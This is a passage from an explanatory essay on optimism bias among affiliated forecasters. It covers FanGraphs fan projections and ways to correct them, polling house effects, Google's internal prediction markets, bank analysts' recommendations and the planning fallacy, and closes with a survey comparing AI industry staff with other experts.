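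In the 2015 check, the computer's projections were more accurate than the fans' for three of the five pitchers. The largest miss was the fans' projection for Mike Pelfrey, which was too pessimistic. He had made only five starts the year before, all of them poor, and fans projected a much worse season for him than the computer did. He beat both projections. Fans may be reacting too strongly to the most recent performances they saw, which for a promising rookie are usually good.

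One of Cameron's readers proposed a different explanation, that fans forecast towards the top of a player's plausible range. Their projection would then exceed the true average by some multiple of the uncertainty, so they would overrate the least proven players most. Later ballots fit this idea fairly well. FanGraphs' *The Fans Are Most Optimistic About Yoan Moncada* lists the ten players whom fans rated furthest above the computer projections in 2017, and nine of them had little major-league experience. Fans projected Moncada for 4.6 WAR per 600 plate appearances and the computer projected 0.6, which is the difference between an All-Star and a reserve. Fans put Trout, by then the best player in baseball, slightly below his computer projection in both 2015 and 2016. FanGraphs' *Where Fans and Projections Disagree* suggests that with a player that good there is "no real upside left to dream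 on".

These comparisons pool all the voters, so they don't show that fans are especially keen on their own team's young players. Enthusiasm for young players in general is more like a field-wide bias than an own-team one. It may also be the more relevant finding for AI, where people usually forecast systems that don't exist yet and so have no record.

### Later seasons

The ballots continued for years, and Appelman, in *2019 fan projections*, was still inviting readers to vote. The comparisons for later seasons don't separate own-team fans from the rest as Allen did, so they can confirm only that fans as a whole run high:

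- For 2015, fans projected 80% of 326 hitters above the computer figure, by an average of about 0.6 WAR per player. They also expected 49 more plate appearances each, but 75% of the hitters were still higher after an adjustment for playing time.
- For 2016, fans were 0.8 WAR per 600 plate appearances above Steamer, over 261 players.
- For 2017, they were at 2.7 WAR per 600 plate appearances and the computer at 2.1, over 264 players.

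FanGraphs' article on the 2016 projections attributes the optimism partly to fans thinking mostly about their favourite teams. This can't explain all of it, because in 2010 about two thirds of the people who voted on a typical player in Allen's sample supported some other team, and their projections were still half a win too high. Wishful thinking may not explain all of that half a win either, since people tend to vote on players they expect to play, and some of those players get hurt or lose their jobs.

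Fans' projections were too high on average, but fans were still fairly good at telling better players from worse ones. Will Larson's *Comparing 2011 Hitter Forecasts* tested 12 sets of projections on five batting statistics. By average rank, the fans came 11th on RMSE, which penalizes consistent over- or underestimation, but sixth on a measure of fit that ignores it. They finished fifth overall in Larson's *Evaluating 2012 Projections* and third in FanGraphs' *Evaluating 2013 Projections* on a measure that again ignores average bias. FanGraphs reported that they were near the bottom on most measures in 2014. In most years, then, a crowd of fans can predict reasonably well which players will do better than others, but its forecasts of how good players will be overall are unreliable.

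Published experts are harder to study this way because few of them forecast both the team they cover and its rivals. The ESPN reporters' predictions averaged almost one win too many per team, which suggests that writing about a team for a living doesn't remove the bias. But no reporter covering a different team forecast the same records, so this figure, unlike Allen's, can't be split into a part that everyone shares and a part that comes with the affiliation.

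## How projection analysts correct for optimism

Fans rank players fairly well but rate most of them too highly, so baseball analysts usually adjust fans' projections instead of discarding them. Some adjustments need only a total that the projections should match, while others need past results or every voter's individual ballot. Some uses need no adjustment. For example, FanGraphs left the 2016 projections unadjusted when it listed the players whom fans rated furthest above the computer projections, and taking the same amount off every player wouldn't have changed the list.

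### Scaling projections to a known total

The simplest correction is deflation. An analyst adds up the projections, works out what the total should be, and scales every projection by the same factor so that they sum to that total.

In FanGraphs' *More Optimistic Forecasts*, the baseball analyst Tom Tango corrected for optimism in fans' projections of the 329 pitchers who had at least eight fan votes before the 2010 season. Their projections added up to 570 wins above replacement (WAR). According to a comment below the article, all pitchers together should produce about 430, and the pitchers fans hadn't projected should contribute roughly zero, because a replacement-level player is worth zero WAR by definition. Dividing 430 by 570 gives about 0.75, so a pitcher projected at 4 WAR drops to 3.

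The fans' win-loss projections support this figure. The fans projected 2,410 wins and 2,036 losses for the same pitchers, although every game produces one of each. Turning 138 of the wins into losses, as suggested in the comment, would leave believable totals of 2,272 and 2,174. Those 138 wins nearly equal the surplus of 140 WAR.

Projections for position players were harder to deflate because fans had projected only 220 of them, while nearly 700 had played in 2009. An incomplete group has no fixed total, so Tango used his own forecasts for the same 220 players as a benchmark, as he explained in another FanGraphs article. The fans' projections totaled 685 WAR, 38% more than his 496. Their total also exceeded the just under 600 WAR that all of the nearly 700 players had produced in 2009.

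David Appelman lowered the projections before using them to produce team standings in FanGraphs' *Quick FAN Standings*. The original projections were too high by about 4 wins per team for pitchers and about 6 for batters. The 30 adjusted win totals add up to 2,430, the number of games in a season.

Analysts have to recalculate the deflation factor for each set of projections. Dave Cameron estimated that fans' projections are usually about 20% too high, a much smaller excess than Tango found in 2010. Correcting for a 20% excess means dividing by 1.2, which lowers a projection by 17%. This correction reduced Brett Lawrie's 2013 projection from 5.7 WAR to 4.8.

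Deflation also corrects only the total. In Cameron's figures for FanGraphs, it brings the fans' total to within 2 WAR of Steamer's, but the fans' projections for young players are still higher. Even after deflation, fans projected 5.1 WAR for the 20-year-old Bryce Harper, while Steamer projected 3.0. A single multiplier can't fix this, because it leaves the ranking of the players unchanged.

### Typical seasons and average seasons

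Several of Tango's readers objected that the fans may not have made a mistake. One said he projected a reasonable season for each player and didn't take off 200 plate appearances for an injury that might never happen. He would rather be close on nine players out of ten and badly wrong about the tenth than cut every player's projection by 10%.

Such a forecaster gives the most likely outcome (the mode) or the middle one (the median), and adding up either across players need not give the true total. Suppose each of ten players has an 80% chance of a healthy season worth 3 WAR and a 20% chance of an injury that reduces it to 0.5. The average outcome is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.5 WAR. The table compares a fan who projects the typical season for everyone with an analyst who projects the average. Both know the exact odds and have no favourite team.

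| | Projecting 3 for everyone | Projecting 2.5 for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Total projected | 30 | 25 |
| Expected true total | 25 | 25 |
| Mean error | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| RMSE | 1.12 | 1.00 |

The fan looks biased by half a win per player, and the total is 20% too high, the same excess that Cameron attributes to real fans. Deflating every player's projection to 2.5 wins removes the apparent bias and improves the RMSE, but it makes the average miss larger because none of the players will produce 2.5 wins. An analyst who wants a team's total should use the averages, while someone betting on whether one player will beat a given number should use the median.

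Tango accepted the objection as it applied to playing time and wrote an article defending the fans, using the example of ten batters described earlier. In that example, any guess between 550 and 600 plate appearances minimises the average miss. He concluded that fans could justifiably guess about 10% above the true average, although the median in his example is 17% above it.

If fans projected healthy seasons and were otherwise unbiased, every injured player and half of the rest would fall short of their projections. With 20% of players injured, 60% would fall short. In 2010, according to FanGraphs, 64% of players fell short of projections by other teams' fans, and 73% fell short of projections by their own team's fans. Injuries to 28% of players would account for the first figure, but the second would require injuries to 46%, and both groups were projecting the same players in the same season.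 Healthy-season projections might therefore explain optimism that all fans share, but they don't explain why own-team fans were more optimistic than the rest.

They probably don't explain most of the shared optimism either. Fans projected 39,310 innings for the 329 pitchers, about 90% of the innings in a season. One reader thought this sounded right, since minor-league call-ups pitch some of the rest. The fans' excess must then come mostly from how well they expected pitchers to pitch. They projected an average of 3.98 earned runs per nine innings, where 4.3 was normal. Over 39,310 innings, the difference is about 1,400 runs, or 140 wins at ten runs per win, which matches the surplus. (The match is a little too good, because the pitchers left out are mostly worse than average, so those included should have been somewhat better than 4.3.)

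Hitters show much the same pattern. In the 2015 comparison by FanGraphs, fans' forecasts exceeded the computer's by 0.6 WAR per hitter. About 0.16 WAR of that, or roughly a quarter, came from the 49 extra plate appearances that fans expected from each hitter. This doesn't completely answer the objection, because a healthy player's hitting can also collapse, and fans may leave that possibility out too.

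Another of Tango's readers proposed preventing the playing-time problem instead of correcting it. Voters would fill in a whole team at once, as in a system he attributed to Baseball Prospectus, and couldn't give its pitchers more than about 1,458 innings in total. They would have to take innings from one pitcher to give them to another, but they could still overestimate how well every pitcher would perform.

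### Subtracting a group's past error

When results are available, an analyst can measure a group's bias directly by calculating its mean error over a past season. The analyst then subtracts that error from each of the group's new projections and, if there is more than one group, combines the adjusted figures.

For 2010, St. Louis Cardinals fans projected Colby Rasmus at 4.6 wins above replacement (WAR), and fans of other teams projected him at 3.1. That season, fans overestimated their own team's players by about one win and other teams' players by about half a win. Subtracting those errors gives 3.6 and 2.6, whose simple average is 3.1. In practice, analysts would know the errors only in time to correct the 2011 projections.

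A weighted average should do better if one group is more accurate. Write v₁ and v₂ for the variances of the two groups' errors and c for their covariance, which measures how far they miss in the same direction on the same players. The weight on the first group that minimizes the expected squared error is:

weight = (v₂ − c) ÷ (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

The error variances for 2010 were about 3.41 for own-team fans and 2.99 for others. If their errors were independent, c would be zero, own-team fans would get a weight of 47%, and Rasmus would again come out at 3.1. But an injury to Rasmus makes both groups wrong at once. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, the own-team weight falls to 18% and the projection to 2.8. If the correlation is above about 0.94, the best weight is zero or less, and the analyst would do better to use the other fans' 2.6 alone. The variances come from rounded figures,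 so the weight is imprecise, but they suggest that splitting the difference gives the Cardinals fans too much weight.

Subtracting the mean error can greatly improve a forecast's accuracy. FanGraphs' *Comparing 2010 Hitter Forecasts Part 1* tested six sets of projections on the 266 hitters whom all six covered. These are the results for runs scored:

| Projections | RMSE | Mean error | RMSE after subtracting the mean error |
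|---|---|---|---|
| Marcel | 24.43 | 7.12 | 23.36 |
| ZiPS | 25.59 | 11.24 | 22.98 |
| CHONE | 25.35 | 10.75 | 22.96 |
| FanGraphs fans | 29.24 | 17.75 | 23.24 |
| ESPN | 26.58 | 13.26 | 23.03 |
| CBS | 27.43 | 15.09 | 22.91 |

With bias removed, the fans go from clearly the worst to nearly level with everyone else. Marcel, a deliberately simple computer system, goes from best to worst, though by a trivial margin. The last column is calculated using the rule that mean squared error equals bias squared plus variance. For the fans, 29.24² − 17.75² is about 540, and its square root is 23.24.

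These are the largest improvements that subtracting the bias could have achieved, because the analyst, Will Larson, calculated the bias from the same season he was correcting. When a reader asked whether the biases were consistent from year to year, he said he didn't know. Fans' projections as a whole have been too high in every season described so far, so the direction of the bias seems dependable, but its size has varied.

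Even the computer systems' projections were too high in 2010. Larson suggested that this happens partly because players without projections replace some of those who have them, which makes all the forecasts look too high even if no one was optimistic. If so, only the amount by which the fans' overestimate of 17.75 runs exceeds the computers' 7 to 11 reflects the fans' own optimism.

A league-wide decline in hitting can also make projections too optimistic, even if they would have been unbiased the year before. FanGraphs' *Adjusting Projection Analysis to League Run Scoring Environment* describes an old exchange in which Tango argued for adjusting projections to the league average before judging their accuracy. Nate Silver, who has built forecasting systems for baseball and elections, agreed for rate statistics, with a qualification. The adjustment is sensible for comparing forecasters, but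 it hides any error they made about the league as a whole. An analyst measuring field-wide bias should therefore leave that error in.

Subtracting the same amount from every player's projection can't correct them all accurately. The average gap is half a win, but the gap for Rasmus is 1.5 wins, so subtracting the average still leaves his projection off by one win.

### Playing time from own fans, rates from everyone else

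Own-team fans forecast playing time slightly better than other fans did and performance worse, so Dave Allen suggested in his article for FanGraphs taking each part from the group that is better at it:

hybrid WAR = own fans' plate appearances × other fans' WAR per plate appearance

Suppose own-team fans expect a player to get 550 plate appearances and produce 4.2 WAR per 600, while others expect 600 plate appearances at a rate of 3. The own-team fans' projection is 3.85 WAR, and the others' is 3. The hybrid combines the own-team fans' playing time with the others' rate, which gives 550 ÷ 600 × 3, or 2.75 WAR.

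The method needs separate forecasts of playing time and performance from each group, and past results showing which group is better at forecasting each. Own-team fans are only slightly better at forecasting playing time, so most of the hybrid's advantage comes from leaving out their performance forecasts. It does not correct any optimism in everyone else's performance forecasts.

FanGraphs also gives individual cases from early in the 2010 season, in which a team's own fans did not always make the best playing-time forecasts. New York Yankees fans expected 96 games from Randy Winn and others expected 110. He was on pace for 105, so the midpoint of 103 was better than either. Chicago White Sox fans expected 81 games from Jayson Nix and others expected 98. He was on pace for 54, so averaging the forecasts would have been less accurate than using the White Sox fans' forecast alone.

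Multiplying accurate averages for a hitter's playing time and his rate of production can also understate his expected total, because teams play hitters more when they hit well. Suppose a player has an even chance of earning 4 WAR in 600 plate appearances or 1 WAR in 300. His expected total is 2.5 WAR. But he averages 450 plate appearances and a rate of 3 WAR per 600, and multiplying those gives only 2.25.

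FanGraphs uses a similar hybrid in its own projections. *FANS vs the Depth Charts* explains that the site's Depth Charts combine performance forecasts from two computer systems, Steamer and ZiPS, with playing time that staff set by hand. Staff base the playing time on news about injuries and competition for places.

Separating playing time from performance also helps analysts find where forecasts disagree. In 2015, fans projected Mike Trout for 8.2 WAR in 686 plate appearances, and the Depth Charts projected 8.6 in 644. Scaling the fans' figure to 644 plate appearances gives 7.7, so fans were more pessimistic about Trout's performance than they appeared to be from their total.

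### Comparing each voter's own-team and other projections

With the individual ballots, which Appelman had, an analyst could answer the earlier objection that own-team voters may simply be more generous to every player. The method is to fit this regression:

projection = voter effect + player effect + β × own team + error

The voter effect is how generously a voter rates players in general, and the player effect is how highly voters in general rate a player. "Own team" equals 1 if the player is on the voter's favourite team and 0 if not. The coefficient β is the extra amount voters give their own team's players.

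Here is an invented example with three voters and two players:

| Voter | Favourite team | Cardinals player | Cubs player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Cardinals | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Bob | Cubs | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Cy | Cardinals | 6.0 | No vote |

The Cardinals player gets 5.5 from his own fans and 3.4 from the other voter, a gap of 2.1. The Cubs player gets 3.0 from his own fan and 3.6 from the other group, a gap of −0.6. The average gap is 0.75.

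The regression gives a different answer, a β of 0.5. Ann puts the Cardinals player 1.4 wins above the Cubs player, while Bob puts him only 0.4 above. Own-team bias counts twice in the 1.0 difference between those gaps, because it raises Ann's figure for the Cardinals player and Bob's for the Cubs player, so β is half of 1.0. Ann is also 1.1 wins more generous than Bob to every player, and the comparison of groups wrongly included part of that in own-team bias. Cy's 6.0 doesn't affect β, because he might be just as enthusiastic about every other player.

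The regression therefore removes selection by general optimism, but it ignores people like Cy. If the most devoted fans vote only on their own team, β describes only less devoted fans and may be too low. The regression also doesn't remove the effect of people choosing a team because they admire its players.

β measures only the gap between the two groups, so to find out which group is right, the analyst has to compare their average projections with what the players did. Using errors instead of projections in the regression wouldn't help, because β would be the same.

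### Moving projections towards a statistical baseline

Analysts can also start from a forecast that nobody's hopes have influenced and let people move it only part of the way towards their own view. Statisticians call this shrinkage:

adjusted projection = baseline + w × (fans' projection − baseline)

The weight w is usually between 0, which gives the baseline alone, and 1, which gives the fans' projection alone. For Bryce Harper, with Steamer as the baseline, a weight of 0.3 would give 3.0 + 0.3 × 2.1, or about 3.6 WAR.

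The 0.3 is invented for illustration. To estimate w, an analyst takes several past seasons and fits a line that uses how far fans projected players above the baseline to predict how far those players beat it. The slope is w, and the intercept corrects for general optimism. If fans average 0.6 WAR above an unbiased baseline and w is 0.3, the intercept is −0.18. A player whom fans rate exactly 0.6 higher then keeps his baseline projection, and only a gap other than 0.6 changes it.

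A simple baseline can be enough. Marcel is named after a monkey because it "uses as little intelligence as possible", according to Baseball-Reference's *Marcel the Monkey Forecasting System*. In Larson's 2010 test, it had the smallest uncorrected root-mean-square error of the six projection systems for runs, home runs and runs batted in.

Combining forecasts generally works well in baseball. In FanGraphs' *2014 Projection Review (Updated)*, the top three systems overall on the measure of fit that ignores average bias all used other forecasts as inputs. One of them, Larson's own weighted average, ranked only 15th of 21 for hitters on RMSE, which includes average bias. The average of several forecasts that all run high also runs high, so averaging doesn't replace a correction for bias.

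Shrinkage works least well when the baseline is based on little data. Steamer had almost no major-league statistics for a 20-year-old, and people who had watched him might have known something useful. A fixed w would discard the same share of their opinion as it does for a veteran with ten seasons of statistics. Larson, again for FanGraphs, found a way to identify the uncertain cases in advance. When six forecasts of a player's home runs were more spread out, their average missed by about 0.8 more home runs for each additional home run in their standard deviation. The spread shows which projections to trust less, but not whether the fans or the baseline will be closer.

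Another way to use a baseline is to show it to people and ask them only how they would change it. FanGraphs did this with its projected team standings. Readers said whether each team's win total was about right, a little too high or low, or off by more than four wins, and the site converted the answers into wins. *You Guys Officially Don’t Like Our Royals Projection* reports that readers' changes averaged 0.2 wins per team in 2016, and *Here Is What You Think of Our Team Projections* puts the average at 0.2 wins every year. When fans projected players from scratch, Appelman had found an excess of about ten wins per team.

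The baseline probably helped, but the two exercises differ in other ways. Any reader could vote on all 30 teams, so most of the votes on a team presumably came from people who didn't support it. The available answers also made it hard to express large changes. Baseball Prospectus's podcast guests, each a specialist in one club, seem to have been more optimistic. According to Baseball Prospectus, only four of the 30 guests predicted fewer wins than its computer system PECOTA did.

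A small average can also hide large changes to particular teams. In 2016, voters wanted to add nearly six wins to the computer's projection of 77 wins for the Kansas City Royals, the defending champions. Of those who voted on the Royals, 71% chose the highest option. Such changes sometimes contain useful information. Before the 2017 season, readers expected more wins than the computer did for the Milwaukee Brewers, the Colorado Rockies and the Yankees, and FanGraphs thought afterwards that this looked good. But the readers also failed to foresee collapses by the San Francisco Giants and New York Mets.

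### Correcting election polls

Election forecasters use some polls from firms openly affiliated with a party. Some firms also regularly show better results for one party than other firms do, a tendency known as a house effect. To correct for it, an analyst averages the differences between a firm's polls and others taken in the same race at about the same time, then subtracts that average from the firm's next poll. The calculation resembles the regression with voter and player effects, with polling firms as the voters and races as the players.

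Comparing polling firms with one another can't reveal an error they all share. To find one, the analyst needs election results. After the 2010 elections, Silver calculated in the New York Times that 105 polls by Rasmussen Reports and its subsidiary had overstated Republican candidates' margins by almost 4 points on average. Subtracting those 4 points at the next election would help only if the firm's methods and the voters it missed stayed much the same.

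Polls released by campaigns need a separate correction because a campaign can choose which of its polls to release. FiveThirtyEight, the forecasting site that Silver founded, has assumed, as a rule of thumb, that such polls are roughly four or five points too favourable to the side that paid for them.

Selective release could produce an error of that size even if every poll was unbiased. In an even race, a poll of 600 people measures a candidate's lead with a standard error of about 4 points. If a campaign commissions four such polls and publishes only the most favorable one, the published lead will be about 4 points too high on average. A campaign that publishes every poll shouldn't get the same deduction, so the right correction depends on how many polls the campaign withheld, which outsiders usually don't know.

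## Forecasts by company staff, bank analysts and project planners

Company staff and bank analysts resemble the employees of an AI developer more closely than baseball fans do, because they have money or a career at stake in what they forecast. The most detailed evidence comes from Google, where employees bet on the company's future in an internal prediction market. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) covers the market's first two and a half years, starting in April 2005, during which 1,463 people made 70,706 trades. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) adds markets at the carmaker Ford and at a basic-materials company called Firm X in the published version.

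### How Google's markets worked

Each market covered a question, such as whether Google would launch chat within Gmail by the end of the quarter. Staff traded securities, one for each possible answer. A security paid one Gooble, a unit of play money, if its answer was right and nothing otherwise, so its price can be read as a probability. Someone who thinks a project has a 60% chance of finishing on time expects to gain 0.15 Goobles by buying "on time" at 0.45.

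Traders who thought the price of "on time" was too high could buy "late" instead, or swap one Gooble for a security of each kind and sell the "on time" one. Pessimists could therefore bet about as easily as optimists.

Google gave all traders the same number of Goobles at the start of each quarter and converted their holdings at the end into raffle tickets for $10,000 worth of prizes, or about $25 to $100 per active trader. Many of the markets were about the company's official quarterly objectives. About a third were for fun, including one on the reviews of a Star Wars film. Cowgill and his co-authors could tell which outcome was better for Google in 157 of the 270 markets, and measured optimism in those.

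### Optimism about the company's own projects

Cowgill and colleagues found that, in markets with two answers, the answer that was better for Google traded at an average of 46% but came true only 20% of the time, counting each trade equally. Google advised staff to set objectives that they would meet 65% of the time, so traders seem to have allowed for some failures, but not nearly enough.

Markets with five answers, which were typically ranges for something like the number of Gmail users, showed little optimism. Over all 157 markets, traders overpriced the best outcome for Google by about 10 points compared with a neutral one. Cowgill and Zitzewitz broke this down by subject:

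| Subject | Markets | Overpricing of the best outcome, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing projects on time | 38 | 24 | 7 |
| Product quality | 22 | 9 | 8 |
| Demand for Google's products | 51 | 4 | 5 |
| News from outside the company | 42 | −11 | 5 |

Only the optimism about finishing projects on time is clearly more than chance, and traders were too pessimistic about outside news. This counts against desire as the main explanation, because staff who wanted Google to do well, or who had joined because they thought highly of it, should also have been too optimistic about demand and outside news. Attention and incentives fit better. Staff may know the plan for finishing a project better than they know what could delay it, and they had a reason to make their projects look healthy because Google showed the prices on the front page of its intranet.

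Google's share price more than tripled over the period, and most of that rise came in 2005, when the prediction markets were most optimistic, so a disappointing couple of years is unlikely to explain the bias. Larger trades were less biased, which is a better reason for caution about the result. When Cowgill and colleagues weighted trades by the number of securities that changed hands, the overall optimism fell from 10 points to 4, which is small enough to be chance.

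The markets also can't show whether Google's staff were more optimistic about their own company meeting its deadlines than about rivals such as Microsoft meeting theirs, because the staff made no comparable forecasts for rivals.

### New staff and good days on the stock market

Recently hired employees were more likely to take the optimistic side of a trade. Most of them had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they may have mistaken deadlines for forecasts, whereas experienced staff knew they were goals. The link between a recent hiring date and optimism was strongest in markets on deadlines and demand, which supports this explanation. But people hired later may also have been more optimistic by temperament, which can't be ruled out by comparing newer with longer-serving staff.

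Friends of people working on a project also tended to be optimistic. The project's own team seemed about as optimistic, but there were too few of them to be sure. The two groups together made only about 10% of the trades, so the rest of the company must at least have failed to correct for their optimism.

The markets were more optimistic after Google's shares rose. A 2% rise in a day, a typical movement, added about 4 points to the overpricing of optimistic outcomes the next day, according to Cowgill and colleagues. The effect disappeared a day later. If the share price had risen because the projects were going well, the market prices should have stayed up.

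This is the most revealing of the Google comparisons. A company's workforce and incentives hardly change overnight, so neither selection nor a steady wish to impress managers can explain a bias that appears and disappears within two days. Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the bias to mood, which is closer to desire than to any of the other four explanations, though not identical to it.

Some of the optimism may still have been deliberate, since an employee could buy "on time" to reassure her boss. In at least one market, however, traders gave poor odds on an appointment that Google had failed to make for six quarters. A senior executive then joked at a company meeting about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Cowgill and Zitzewitz conclude that strategy, overconfidence, mood and inexperience all played a part.

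### How the bias faded

Traders overpriced the best outcomes by about 21 points in 2005, 3 points in 2006 and 9 points in 2007, though the 2006 and 2007 figures are not clearly different from zero. The fitted trend in overpricing reaches zero before the end of the period. This is some evidence against deliberate distortion, because staff had as much reason to flatter their managers in 2007 as in 2005.

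Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the improvement to learning and to less skilled traders dropping out. Traders who had made money tended to bet against the optimistic side and were more likely to keep trading in later quarters. Making more trades improved people's judgement of some other pricing errors but had no clear effect on their optimism. So the market may have improved mostly because the better forecasters stayed, rather than because individuals became less optimistic.

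Such forecasts are hard to correct because the bias can change from year to year. An analyst who measured the bias in 2005 and subtracted 21 points from the price of every optimistic outcome in 2006 would have left those prices about 18 points too low.

Google started a second internal market in 2020, and about 15,000 employees had used it by late 2022. Its founder writes that the same optimism also appeared there (Schwarz, in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*), though he doesn't say how large the bias was. In 2022, the market held a contest on large language models that included questions such as whether Google would build them into Gmail by spring 2023. Schwarz regrets not having asked the same about Microsoft and Outlook. Matching questions of that kind would have tested for own-team bias. Anthropic announced its own internal market in 2024.

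The forecasts that a company lets outsiders see aren't a random sample of the ones its staff make, and outsiders may never see the least flattering ones. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases, at different companies, in which senior managers had an internal prediction market closed or restricted after it predicted trouble with a project.

### Staff markets against the firms' own experts

A group of employees can be biased and still forecast more accurately than the person whose job is to forecast. At Ford, an expert forecast the weekly sales of six vehicle models, and staff traded in a prediction market on the same figures. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the expert's official forecast with the market's forecast from just before the official one was issued. Most traders never saw the official forecast.

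Google and Firm X had no official forecasts, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared prices from the first day of trading with an estimate of the product manager's forecast. Before a market opened on a question such as the number of Gmail users, the manager divided the possible results into five ranges that seemed equally likely. The midpoint of the middle range is therefore roughly the manager's median forecast.

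| Firm and subject | Expert forecast | Reduction in mean squared error from using the market | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, vehicle sales | Official forecast | 26% | 0.104 |
| Google, demand | Ranges set by product managers | 27% | 0.00004 |
| Firm X, economic statistics | Ranges set by experts | 8% | 0.002 |
| Firm X, economic statistics | Single threshold set by experts | 9% | 0.002 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two sources were equally accurate. Ford's improvement could plausibly be luck, since it rests on only 78 forecasts. A 26% cut in mean squared error reduces the typical miss, measured by RMSE, by only 14%.

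These results provide little evidence about whether affiliation harms accuracy. The experts and traders worked for the same companies, so each comparison was between affiliated forecasters. The Google comparison is also limited to demand, where the market showed almost no optimism. Optimism was large on the yes-or-no questions about deadlines, but nobody had set ranges for those.

Nearly all of Firm X's markets were about outside events, such as inflation and commodity prices. They showed no general optimism, which fits the pattern at Google. At Ford, staff also bet on whether focus groups would like possible features for new cars, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner. They overpriced these bets by about 11 points on average. The 2013 version of the study called this optimism, but it could also be a preference for buying, because betting on a good outcome at Ford always meant buying. The abstract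 of the published version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) mentions optimism only at Google.

### Bank analysts and their banks' clients

Analysts at investment banks publish forecasts of companies' earnings and advise investors whether to buy the shares. The same banks earn fees from underwriting, which means managing a company's sale of new shares. An analyst whose bank has underwritten a company's shares is an affiliated forecaster. Analysts at other banks cover the same company without that connection.

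Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, compared affiliated and unaffiliated analysts in the United States. Affiliated analysts gave more favourable recommendations and forecast faster long-term growth, but their earnings forecasts were generally no higher. Investors seem to have partly allowed for this bias. Share prices fell further after a "hold" recommendation from an affiliated analyst than after one from an unaffiliated analyst, as if investors suspected that the affiliated analyst meant "sell".

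The gap between the groups doesn't show which was right. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, found that newly listed shares did worse after buy recommendations from the underwriter's own analysts than after those from other analysts. Information can't explain this result, because the underwriter's analysts should know the company better, as their colleagues have seen its books. The other four explanations remain possible. Incentives are an obvious candidate, but selection could also explain the result, since a company may favour a bank whose analyst sincerely admires it.

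*Equity Underwriting Relationships and Analyst Independence in Europe* found that underwriters' analysts were more optimistic about shares their bank had underwritten than about the other shares they covered. This comparison removes part of the selection problem because, like the regression with voter effects, it controls for an analyst's general generosity. A bank could still have won the business of the companies its analysts liked best. Unlike the American analysts, these analysts were also more optimistic in their earnings forecasts.

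### Deliberate distortion or sincere optimism

An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too positive in everything she publishes about it. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014) based a test on this in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, comparing each analyst's recommendation with the earnings forecast she issued at the same time.

Suppose most analysts rate a company "hold" and expect it to earn $1.00 per share. One analyst says "strong buy" and forecasts $1.10. Her forecast fits her recommendation, so she is probably a sincere optimist. Another says "strong buy" but forecasts $0.98, which makes his recommendation stronger than his forecast seems to justify. The difference matters to him because the company will soon report its earnings and anyone can then see how far off his forecast was, while there is no set date for checking a recommendation.

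Malmendier and Shanthikumar found considerable deliberate distortion, and more of it where analysts had stronger incentives. Affiliated analysts were particularly prone to it, and in the 2007 version of the study the researchers called it a major explanation for these analysts' favourable recommendations. Lin and McNichols found the same pattern of favourable recommendations alongside ordinary earnings forecasts.

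The test can distinguish incentives from the sincere explanations, but it can't distinguish desire, attention and selection from one another. It can also mislead. An analyst may expect poor earnings this year and rapid growth later, which would make a "strong buy" recommendation consistent with a low earnings forecast. The low forecast may also be a favour to the company, whose managers like to announce that they have beaten expectations. The mismatch would then still be a sign of distortion, but the earnings forecast wouldn't show what the analyst believes.

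A similar test for an AI executive would compare a public prediction with a decision that will cost the company money if the forecast behind it is wrong. If the executive predicts that AI will soon do most office work, but the company signs a ten-year lease on offices for thousands of new staff, the prediction is suspect.

### Predicting when one's own work will be done

Google's traders were most optimistic about deadlines. Even with no share price or manager to consider, people underestimate how long their tasks will take. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, and it occurs even when people know that similar tasks have overrun.

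In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 university students when they would finish their honours theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55. About 30% finished by the date they had predicted. When the students were asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, their average estimate was 49 days, which was still too short.

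In another of the experiments, observers predicted when someone else would finish a task. They made the opposite error, expecting the work to take longer than it did. They also made more use of the person's past record than people predicting their own work did, who mostly described how they planned to do it.

The observers and the people doing the work differed in both what they wanted and what they thought about, so that comparison can't separate the effects of desire and attention. A further experiment separates them better. The researchers asked some participants, chosen at random, to recall how long similar tasks had taken them and to explain how that experience applied to the task at hand. Their predictions were no longer too optimistic. Participants who recalled past tasks without making the connection were as optimistic as ever. Both groups presumably had the same desire to finish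 early, so the difference must come from what they paid attention to.

The finding applies most directly to an AI developer's forecasts of its own work, such as when its next model will be ready. Forecasting when any company will reach a milestone is different because other people do most of the work, though an engineer may well start from her own team's plans. If outsiders resemble the observers in this study, they will overestimate how long progress takes, and part of any gap between their forecasts and those of the developer's staff will be due to the outsiders' error.

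## Surveys that compare AI company staff with other forecasters

If working for an AI developer makes people too optimistic about AI as a whole, developers' staff should forecast faster progress than outsiders who answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025, with 339 experts: 76 AI industry employees, 76 computer scientists, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Murphy and colleagues found very little difference between the four groups' forecasts, even though the heads of the largest AI companies were publicly predicting much faster progress than the panel.

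### Who counts as industry staff

LEAP's researchers looked for industry staff among contributors to frontier models (the most capable of their time) and at well-funded AI companies. Of the 1,640 people in their eventual candidate pool, 57 (3.5%) completed a survey, compared with about 8.5% of the computer scientists and economists and 11% of the policy researchers. The industry group grew to 76 after the researchers reclassified people by their reported employer and included some whom other invitees had recommended.

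Only 20 of the 76 people in LEAP's industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. Another 21 had contributed to a leading model or worked for another large or well-funded AI company. The other 35 came from elsewhere, such as the lists of well-cited computer scientists. LEAP's industry results therefore come mostly from people outside the few companies most relevant here.

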